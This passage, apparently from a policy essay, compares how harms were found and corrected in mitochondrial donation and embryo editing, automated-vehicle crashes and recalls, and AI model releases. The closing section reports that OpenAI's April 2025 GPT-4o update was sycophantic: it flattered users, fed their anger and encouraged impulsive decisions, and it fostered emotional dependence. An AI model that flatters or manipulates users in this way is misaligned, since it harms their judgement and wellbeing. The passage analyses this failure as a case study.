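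The technical obstacles may be shrinking. In June 2026 researchers at Columbia University reported using base editing, which can change a single DNA letter, in human embryos. According to Moran, in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*, this avoids the chromosome damage caused when conventional CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA. Gefen (2026), in *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos*, notes that the embryos were not intended for pregnancy. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that the prospect of engineered embryos has long alarmed bioethicists. If the method proves reliable, the 2015 condition on safety could be met while the condition on societal agreement is no closer, and opponents will no longer be able to object on safety grounds.

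The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan have also challenged the case for prohibition, arguing that new molecular methods could make edits reversible, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). If doctors could restore the original DNA in the next generation, a mistake would no longer pass to all of a person's descendants, which would remove one serious objection to embryo editing. Reversal would do little for the first child, who would already have grown up with the edit in many or all of their cells.

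### Six years to a licence in Britain

Mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy and have their own 37 genes, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause blindness, heart failure or death in infancy. In mitochondrial donation by pronuclear transfer, embryologists fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg. They then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's fertilised egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's fertilised egg. The child gets nearly all of its genes from its parents and its mitochondria mostly from the donor. A daughter can pass those mitochondria on to her own children, so the change is heritable.

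British law banned the use of altered eggs or embryos in treatment. The Department of Health's *Mitochondrial Donation* (2014) explains that a 2009 amendment allowed ministers to make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, and that the government promised not to use this power until the techniques were considered safe and effective. In 2010, researchers asked the government to use it. Ministers consulted the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which convened an expert panel.

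In its first report, in April 2011, the panel found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe but wanted more experiments. It reached much the same view in March 2013. In the meantime, the HFEA ran a public consultation on the ethics. Most participants favoured allowing the treatment under careful control, though the treatment also faced organised opposition. Some opponents called it genetic modification or compared it to cloning, and others objected to a child having three genetic contributors. The government replied that mitochondrial genes don't shape personal characteristics and that every child would be genetically unique.

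After a third review in 2014, the question went to Parliament. MPs approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, according to UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation* (2015). Three weeks later the Lords voted 280 to 48 against an attempt to block them (UK Parliament's *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation* (2015)). The votes settled whether clinics could go ahead, though they did not resolve the opponents' moral objections.

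Even then the HFEA told clinics to wait for a fourth scientific review. In late 2016 the review panel recommended "cautious" use for patients whom embryo testing was unlikely to help. HFEA's *UK's independent expert panel recommends "cautious adoption" of mitochondrial donation in treatment* gives the panel's main remaining worry as reversion, in which the small amount of the mother's mitochondrial DNA carried over with the nucleus, less than 2%, grows as a share of the total while the embryo develops. The panel could not rule this out. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and approved the first patients in 2018, according to GB News' *Babies born from 3 people's DNA in IVF breakthrough*.

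### What the follow-up found

The clinic published its results in July 2025 in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-two women had their eggs fertilised for the procedure, and eight became pregnant. Seven had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and the eighth woman was still pregnant.

In five of the children, the standard test found none of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA. In the other three, it made up 5%, 12% and 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in their blood. All are well below the 60% or so at which the risk of symptoms rises, but 12% and 16% are much higher than the laboratory work suggested. In 62 embryos unsuitable for treatment, the average was 1.2% and the highest 3.9%. Hyslop and colleagues could not explain the difference by the amount of the mother's material carried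 over. Reversion is one plausible explanation, so the panel's concern about it seems to have been justified. Laboratory studies had identified the risk, but researchers could find out how large it was in children only after some had been born.

British rules slightly delayed the discovery. They bar clinics from measuring the faulty DNA in embryos made by mitochondrial donation, and none of the women chose a prenatal test, so the first measurements came at birth.

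*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all eight children were healthy at birth. One later had a brief form of epilepsy that went away without treatment. Another had a high level of fat in the blood and an abnormal heart rhythm, and both responded to treatment. Nobody can tell whether the procedure caused these conditions, because IVF and the mothers' illnesses also raise some risks. The clinic made a small correction after the one case of abnormal heart rhythm, arranging a heart check at three to six months for every child born this way.

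Most of the follow-up still lies ahead. McFarland and colleagues give the oldest child's age as five, while Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* gives it as just over two. Five of the eight were born to women with mutations that can cause a form of blindness that usually begins in early adulthood, though many people with those mutations never lose their sight. It could take 30 years to learn whether the treatment protected these children. Four of the eight are girls, so some could have children before then. In 2016 an American expert committee suggested using only male embryos at first, which would have kept the change from being inherited until more was known.

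The public waited a long time for news. The Guardian revealed the first births in 2023, with few details about the children's health, according to Scientific American. With so few families, there was a real risk of identifying them, but the HFEA or the clinic could surely have published a basic safety summary sooner.

### What the wait cost

In 2014 the Newcastle researchers estimated that mitochondrial donation would spare about ten children a year from serious disease. On that estimate, it would have spared about 60 children in the six years between their request and the licence. The programme's record suggests a much smaller number, since only eight children were born in the seven years after the first approvals, little more than one a year, and some of them might have stayed well anyway. Starting in 2010 would also have meant using a cruder technique, because Newcastle refined its method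 during the wait.

The wait could still deprive some women of any chance to have a child through mitochondrial donation. IVF works less well with age, and a woman who was 36 when the researchers made their request would have been 42 or 43 when the clinic got its licence. Other women could use embryo testing, which clinics could offer without a change in the law and which led to 18 births in the same programme.

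The last stage of the British process, in which the HFEA considers each patient separately, may have added little. The HFEA had approved all 32 applications it had decided when McFarland and colleagues wrote their paper, and the total had reached 35 by July (HFEA, 2025). Either the clinic, which had received 196 referrals, was already choosing patients carefully, or a simpler check would have been enough. But individual approval gives the regulator a complete record of who has been treated, which would matter a great deal if something went wrong.

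### The birth in Mexico

The first child conceived through mitochondrial donation to prevent an inherited disease was born in April 2016, before Britain had licensed anyone to perform the procedure. His mother carried a mutation that causes Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system, and had already lost two children. According to *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, 2017), John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, worked on the eggs there and then shipped the embryo to an affiliated clinic in Guadalajara.

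*First birth following spindle transfer for mitochondrial replacement therapy* (2017) notes that the press reported the case before Zhang had presented it to other scientists. News of this birth therefore came out within about six months, faster than news of the British births, but much less information followed. The boy was healthy at seven months, with low levels of faulty DNA in the tissues tested. His parents then refused further monitoring unless he needed it medically, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Method behind first successful mitochondrial replacement therapy revealed*. The consent form had not listed the specific risks of the procedure.

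Zhang had no lawful way to run a trial in the United States. Since December 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from accepting applications for trials that involve heritable changes to embryos. This in effect bans the treatment, and Congress has created no process through which evidence could end the ban. In a letter to Zhang, the FDA (2017) said that it had turned down his request for a meeting because of this restriction, that exporting the embryo had broken the rules, and that he was still advertising the technique despite promising not to use it again in the United States without permission.

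*线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese summary of an investigation by *Nature*, reports that clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas now sell mitochondrial donation as an infertility treatment to women who carry no mitochondrial disease. One clinic in Kyiv charges from $7,400. There is very little evidence that the treatment helps. Only one of 30 participants in a 2019 study gave birth, as did six of 25 in a 2023 study, and neither study had a control group. Mary Herbert, who worked on the Newcastle programme and is now running her own trial, called such sales fundamentally wrong.

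Many children born through mitochondrial donation may have no long-term monitoring. In one mouse study that Liu describes, animals with two kinds of mitochondrial DNA seemed healthy at birth, but their tissues began to fail in adulthood. If something similar happened in people, researchers would probably detect it first in the British children, although there may be far more such children elsewhere.

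### What made agreement possible

| | Recombinant DNA | Mitochondrial donation in Britain | Heritable embryo editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | A small number of laboratories | One clinic | Potentially any well-equipped fertility clinic |
| Question | Which precautions does each experiment need? | Should clinics use two named techniques to prevent serious mitochondrial disease? | Should anyone make heritable changes, and for what? |
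| Who decided | NIH | Parliament, then the HFEA | Nobody |
| Time taken | About 2 years | More than 6 years | 11 years so far |

The recombinant DNA and mitochondrial donation processes, which both ended, had few people to persuade, a narrow question and somebody with the authority to answer it. In Britain, that authority seems to have mattered most, since a quarter of the MPs who voted on mitochondrial donation were still opposed. Parliament could settle the question by voting, without reaching a consensus, but the 2015 summit on embryo editing asked for consensus and did not provide for a vote.

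Three cases can't establish that these conditions are enough. The United States faced the same narrow question about mitochondrial disease and had a legislature able to answer it, yet it has kept its ban for 11 years. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since governments are more willing to take up a question they expect to settle. Britain could treat mitochondrial disease as a separate question partly because most people do not think of mitochondrial genes as part of who they are.

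Governments could also split embryo editing into narrower questions, such as whether to allow the correction of one fatal mutation for couples with no other way to have a healthy child of their own, and leave enhancement out. The 2019 proposal for a moratorium would have let each government decide. But patients whose own government did not allow the procedure could still travel, as Zhang's did.

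## Crash data, investigations and recalls of automated vehicles

Automated vehicles allow a closer comparison than the biological cases, because several companies with different degrees of caution have put them on the same American streets under similar rules. Companies do not need federal approval before putting driving software on the road, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a defect and force a recall afterwards. California stages the release by requiring separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and carrying the public.

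### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, or driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city, and nobody needs to supervise it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs Level 4 taxis.

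Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Level 4 systems such as Waymo's fail in different ways. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that supervising a Level 2 system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. A Level 4 car doesn't depend on a driver's attention, but it also has no driver to catch its mistakes. A good safety record for Waymo is therefore not evidence that Autopilot is safe, or vice versa.

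### How many miles would prove a car safe

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Suppose that a car has a fixed chance F of causing a death in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than F, a tester needs a clean record so long that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

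(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F)

The top of that fraction is almost exactly −3 and, for a very small F, the bottom is almost exactly −F, so the answer is about 3/F. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered 1.3 million miles in the previous six years.

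That requirement applies to a car that never kills anyone. To estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, a tester would need to record 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release and would also need other methods.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the 275 million in the first calculation. But that calculation requires miles without any deaths, and at least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved driverless Waymo cars. In both cases another vehicle ran into the Waymo. If both deaths count, the same standard of proof requires about 578 million miles. Counting them biases the comparison against Waymo, because the human rate counts each death once however many vehicles were involved. The comparison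 is also inexact because the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all American roads rather than just city streets, and because the formula assumes that the car never changes, whereas Waymo keeps updating its software.

### Waymo against human drivers

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates much sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo's own safety researchers wrote it. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the study's main results: 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 96% fewer at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists or motorcyclists.

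Waymo's later figures, through June 2026, are similar. Its cars were in about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where the company would have expected about 58 from human drivers. The improvement was smallest for rear-end collisions, where injuries were down by 48%, compared with 96% at intersections, presumably because a Waymo car can avoid running a red light but can't stop the driver behind from hitting it.

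These results depend on the human benchmark. Waymo starts with police-recorded crashes in the counties where it operates, adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This weighting is reasonable because busy streets are more dangerous, but it changes the benchmark a great deal. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The Insurance Institute, which used the whole urban area and made no allowance for unreported crashes, got 1.27.

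The best independent check is the Institute's study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with the crash reports that companies had to file between July 2021 and December 2024. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not been covered in expensive sensors. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard or might have. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

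Waymo and the Institute estimate almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, although Waymo's crash rates for both its cars and human drivers are about two and a half times the Institute's. A deliberately unfair comparison sets Waymo's broad count of its own injury crashes (0.67 per million miles) against the Institute's low figure for human drivers (1.49). Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, though the two figures cover different periods. It is hard to find a plausible benchmark that removes Waymo's advantage.

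In Phoenix, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers, but it was only 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Although Teoh and colleagues did their analysis independently, they had to judge how serious each crash was from the companies' own descriptions, and they relied on Waymo for the number of miles.

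Comparing insurance claims avoids having to decide what counts as a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. Injury claims for Waymo's vehicles were 92% lower than for the average driver and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars.

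### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, or Level 2 systems that were active within 30 seconds of the crash. At first, companies running driverless cars had to report any physical contact, including one case where a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Since 16 June 2025, they have had to report minor crashes only if the damage exceeds a threshold close to the one for police reports of human drivers' crashes. Companies also have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a car had to be towed.

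The new threshold makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but crash counts from before and after June 2025 are no longer directly comparable. The larger problem is that companies still don't have to publish how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of its competitors. The companies that choose to publish may well be the ones with good results.

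Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort these descriptions by type of crash and compared the results with the data fields that companies fill in. The points of contact recorded in those fields showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached the same conclusion from the descriptions in only seven of them. Jang also found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which the other one was, because fleet operators collect any car that can't continue by itself. Measuring severity by towing would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are.

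Jang's method doesn't need mileage data, so it can include every company that files reports. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across oncoming traffic made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. However, these shares don't show how often either group crashes.

Tesla's robotaxi service is the clearest case of missing data. It started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could intervene, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. By then it had reported more than a dozen crashes. Tesla had the descriptions withheld as confidential business information, so outsiders could not tell who was at fault or whether the employee had intervened. A crash rate with an employee on board is weak evidence of how the car would perform alone, and Tesla has not published mileage in enough detail to calculate even that rate.

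Its driverless mileage was still very small last summer. *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), the Chinese technology site 快科技's summary of reporting by Electrek, gives about 380,000 miles by late July. At the Institute's rate for human drivers, that distance would produce about 1.5 crashes. A car that crashed as often as human drivers would have about a 21% chance of having none, so even a crash-free record would have shown little about its safety at that point.

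### Uber's test car in Tempe

It takes much less driving to suspect that automated vehicles are more dangerous than human drivers than to rule it out. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million miles by then. If they had the same death rate as human drivers, the chance of any death in that distance would be about 3%.

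The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. The software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's built-in emergency braking to stop it from interfering with its own driving system. It relied instead on the operator, who was watching a video on her phone.

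The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the main cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to supervise its operators. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Five days before the crash, a manager emailed executives to warn that the cars were routinely getting into accidents and that some operators were badly trained. The public learned of the email from press reports nine months later.

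Uber stopped testing immediately and resumed on a small scale in December 2018, with two people in each car and the built-in braking switched on. It gave up its self-driving unit two years later. Testing with a human supervisor is supposed to be the cautious stage before release, but here the supervision was weak and the test endangered someone who had never agreed to take part. An ethics board reviewing a gene therapy trial would have asked about both consent and supervision.

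### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla released Autopilot to customers in October 2015. On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Model S drove under a lorry crossing the road. Neither he nor Autopilot braked. The public learned of the crash on 30 June, when NHTSA announced an investigation. The agency closed the investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, reasoning that the driver was responsible for watching the road.

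The NTSB disagreed about where the problem lay, and in September 2017 it recommended that manufacturers stop drivers from using such systems on roads they were not designed for. It also recommended that they find a better way to check that drivers were paying attention than sensing pressure on the steering wheel. In March 2019 another Tesla drove under another lorry in Florida, killing the car's driver.

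NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers. NHTSA later said it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to have played a part.

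The update does not seem to have solved the problem. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in cars that had already received it. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. Nobody has published good evidence that the update reduced crashes. If Brown's death was the first credible sign of harm, the disclosure lag was under two months, but the recall took more than seven and a half years, and the correction lag continues.

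The danger was widely known for most of that time, but NHTSA and the NTSB disagreed over whether it was a defect in the car or a mistake by the driver, and more crash reports could not settle that. Tesla also sold far more of these systems than most manufacturers, and its cars send crash data back automatically, so it will tend to have more crashes on record. Without comparable mileage data, it is impossible to say how much of the difference in recorded crashes this explains.

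### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under the same permits as Waymo. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

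Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody mentioned the dragging that followed. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers the company hired later concluded that its staff had tried to rely on the video to show what had happened, over a poor internet connection, instead of telling regulators. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars in November.

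The software fault was rare and Cruise fixed it quickly, but the company suffered far more from concealing it. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

There had been other signs that Cruise was less careful than Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, 38 of them in 2023. Cruise advertised about 5 million driverless miles by autumn 2023. If that figure is right, Cruise had about eight such crashes per million miles, roughly three times the 2023 rate for either Waymo or human drivers in the San Francisco area. Cruise drove mostly in the dense city centre and often at night, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. But regulators would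 have found even a rough rate useful in August 2023, when the state allowed both companies to charge for rides at all hours.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In mid-September 2025 Waymo updated its fleet's software, changing how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way.

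The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault happened on 22 September, about a week after the update. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report from Atlanta. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had probably been similar incidents that nobody had reported. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. They updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, and nobody had been hit by then.

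The fix did not work; if it had, the correction lag would have been an impressive eight weeks. According to GovTech, the Austin school district reported 19 violations in all, and its lawyer wrote that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November assuring the district that updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. In late November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December, when every car already had the new software.

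A later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) found that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo had considered how often human drivers do this. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a bad update affects the whole fleet rather than a single car.

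On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency is examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If that reflects a real improvement, the correction took about six months rather than eight weeks. But citations are an incomplete measure, because they depend on a bus having a camera or a police officer being nearby.

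In its other 2026 recalls, Waymo restricted its cars before it had a permanent fix. After finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded road, it limited driving in bad weather and updated its maps by 20 April, more than two weeks before it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). When some cars drove into closed construction zones, it restricted motorway driving while engineers looked for the cause, according to NHTSA. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report five days later.

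### Who could stop the cars

| | First exposure | First credible sign | First halt, recall or fix | Time from sign to that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test cars | September 2016 | 13 March 2018, manager's email | Testing stopped, March 2018 | Under 1 week |
| Tesla Autopilot | October 2015 | 7 May 2016, Brown's death | Recall, December 2023 | 7 years 7 months |
| Cruise | Early 2022 | 2 October 2023, dragging | Permits suspended, 24 October 2023 | 22 days |
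| Waymo and school buses | Mid-September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | Update complete, 17 November 2025 | 8 weeks |

None of the four companies needed federal approval before putting their cars on the road, but they took between a few days and several years to respond to safety problems. Ownership explains part of the difference. Uber, Cruise and Waymo owned their cars and could take them off the road immediately, and California could withdraw Cruise's permits. Tesla had sold its cars to people who liked Autopilot, and NHTSA had to build a legal case that Autopilot was defective. A deploy-then-fix approach works better when someone is able to halt the deployment and has a reason to do so.

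The speed of the response also depended on how easily people could tell who was driving. If a pedestrian is trapped under an empty car, there is little doubt that the automated system was driving. After a crash in a Level 2 car, which a human must supervise, the company can blame the driver and may be partly right.

### China's rules after the Xiaomi crash

China tightened its driver-assistance rules much faster after a fatal crash than the United States did. On 29 March 2025, three students died in Anhui province when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks. The car had been steering itself at 116 km/h and warned the driver only a few seconds before impact. Xiaomi published the car's data three days later.

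On 16 April the industry ministry called in about 60 representatives of car companies. It told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do or use customers to test unfinished features, and to get official approval for software updates that affect safety. These instructions conflicted with the Chinese technology industry's habit of releasing products quickly and improving them in small steps. The ministry had already announced closer control of updates in February, so the crash probably sped up the change rather than caused it.

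In September 2025 the ministry published draft compulsory safety standards for Level 2 systems, due to apply from 2027. The same month, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s to update their motorway driving software, less than six months after the crash. In December the government issued its first permits for cars that let the driver stop watching the road in some conditions, but only for two models on specified roads. It is too early to know whether any of these measures has reduced deaths, and outsiders may not be able to find out because China publishes much less crash data than the United States.

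### Britain's decision to legislate first

Britain wrote the law before allowing driverless cars to carry the public. Its law commissions began work in 2018, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. A vehicle will need authorisation, and the company behind it will be responsible for how it drives. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, which is roughly what Cruise did. It also restricts marketing that could make people think a driver assistance system can drive by itself. The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from 2026.

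The British Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the American studies use, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's 68% advantage over the average does not show how it compares with a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues accept both comparisons as legitimate, but the comparison with careful drivers is much harder to make because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

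The wait has probably done Britain little harm so far. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided about 55 crashes with serious or fatal injuries in all their driverless miles up to June 2026. About 1,600 people die on British roads each year and many more are seriously injured, so even a fleet as large as Waymo's would have made only a small difference. The harm from further delay would rise quickly if driverless cars became common elsewhere. In the meantime, Britain can learn from American crashes without exposing its own road users to the same risk.

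### RAND's case against waiting

In RAND's 2017 report *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and David Groves simulated US road deaths under 500 scenarios. They compared a policy that let people buy driverless cars once these were 10% safer than the average driver with two that made people wait until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. The model tracked how quickly the cars spread and improved.

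According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, the permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all scenarios over 15 years. Over 30 years, it saved more in every scenario, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

Most of that benefit comes from Kalra and Groves's assumption that releasing driverless cars early makes them spread or improve sooner, because the cars learn by driving. Suppose that 35,000 people a year die on the roads and driverless cars do a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 350 lives a year, or 3,500 in ten years. A fleet of the same size that arrived ten years later but was 90% safer would save 3,150 a year. If the early cars never improved, the later ones would make up the difference in about 15 months, and early release would save fewer lives over 30 years.

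The record only moderately supports the simulation's assumption of steady improvement. Waymo's crash rate was 57% below that of human drivers in 2023 and 71% below in 2024, but it had only 16 relevant crashes in 2023, so the change could easily be chance. Teoh and colleagues compare their figure of 68% with the 64% and 55% found by earlier studies of the same programme. They think Waymo has maintained its safety while moving into new areas, which is an achievement because new areas are presumably harder, but falls short of steady improvement. Updates can also introduce faults, as when one caused Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

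The policy also assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10% safer than a human driver. With the method in *Driving to Safety*, showing that a car's death rate is 10% below the human rate would take about 22 billion miles of driving, about 80 times the distance Waymo has covered without a driver. A regulator could compare rates of less serious crashes instead, which would take about 60 million miles at the Institute's human rate. But a car might have fewer minor crashes than human drivers and still have more fatal ones. In practice, a rule that allowed cars 10% safer than humans would also allow some that were less safe than humans.

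A bad crash can also delay the technology for everyone. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. If releasing mediocre cars makes such crashes more common, people may be slower to adopt later, better ones, and the permissive policy would lose part of its advantage. But neither crash stopped Waymo from expanding, so the damage seems to have been mainly to the companies responsible.

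Waymo followed neither policy exactly. It began testing in 2009 and did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020. By 2024 its cars were close to 75% safer than human drivers, the standard RAND's stricter policy would have required. Most of its early learning came from supervised driving on public roads, which the simulation does not treat as an alternative to selling the cars. A company that had sold cars 10% safer than humans in 2015 might have reached the same standard earlier, or it might have had to shut down its service, as Cruise did.

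## Incident reports and withdrawn releases of AI models

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user at once, much as Waymo can take its cars off the road. OpenAI has withdrawn one faulty release within days and cancelled another before launch. AI companies have been much slower to correct harms that build up gradually. Most of what outsiders know about failures comes from the companies' own reports.

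### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, its default model. The update was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on 25 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and by Sunday 27 April staff had seen from user feedback and their own monitoring that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, so the fault could have reached many people in those five days.

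Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the updated model felt slightly off. But it did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

A larger advance test would probably not have helped, because it would still have measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. The training had a similar flaw, because OpenAI had started to reward the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. The company thinks this weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

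Users found the fault quickly after the full release because they could compare the new version with the one they had used a week earlier, and many posted the worst examples online. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. This is probably the best result deploy-then-fix has had in AI, though OpenAI could have avoided the faulty release by listening to its own testers.

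### Emotional dependence and self-harm

OpenAI already knew of a slower problem with GPT-4o, which was that users might come to rely on it emotionally. In the model's August 2024 safety report, OpenAI wrote that some early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with it, and that emotional reliance needed more study. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with about 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it, though the trial couldn't show which caused which. Two months later, OpenAI admitted that its work on emotional reliance was still not part of its pre-launch checks.

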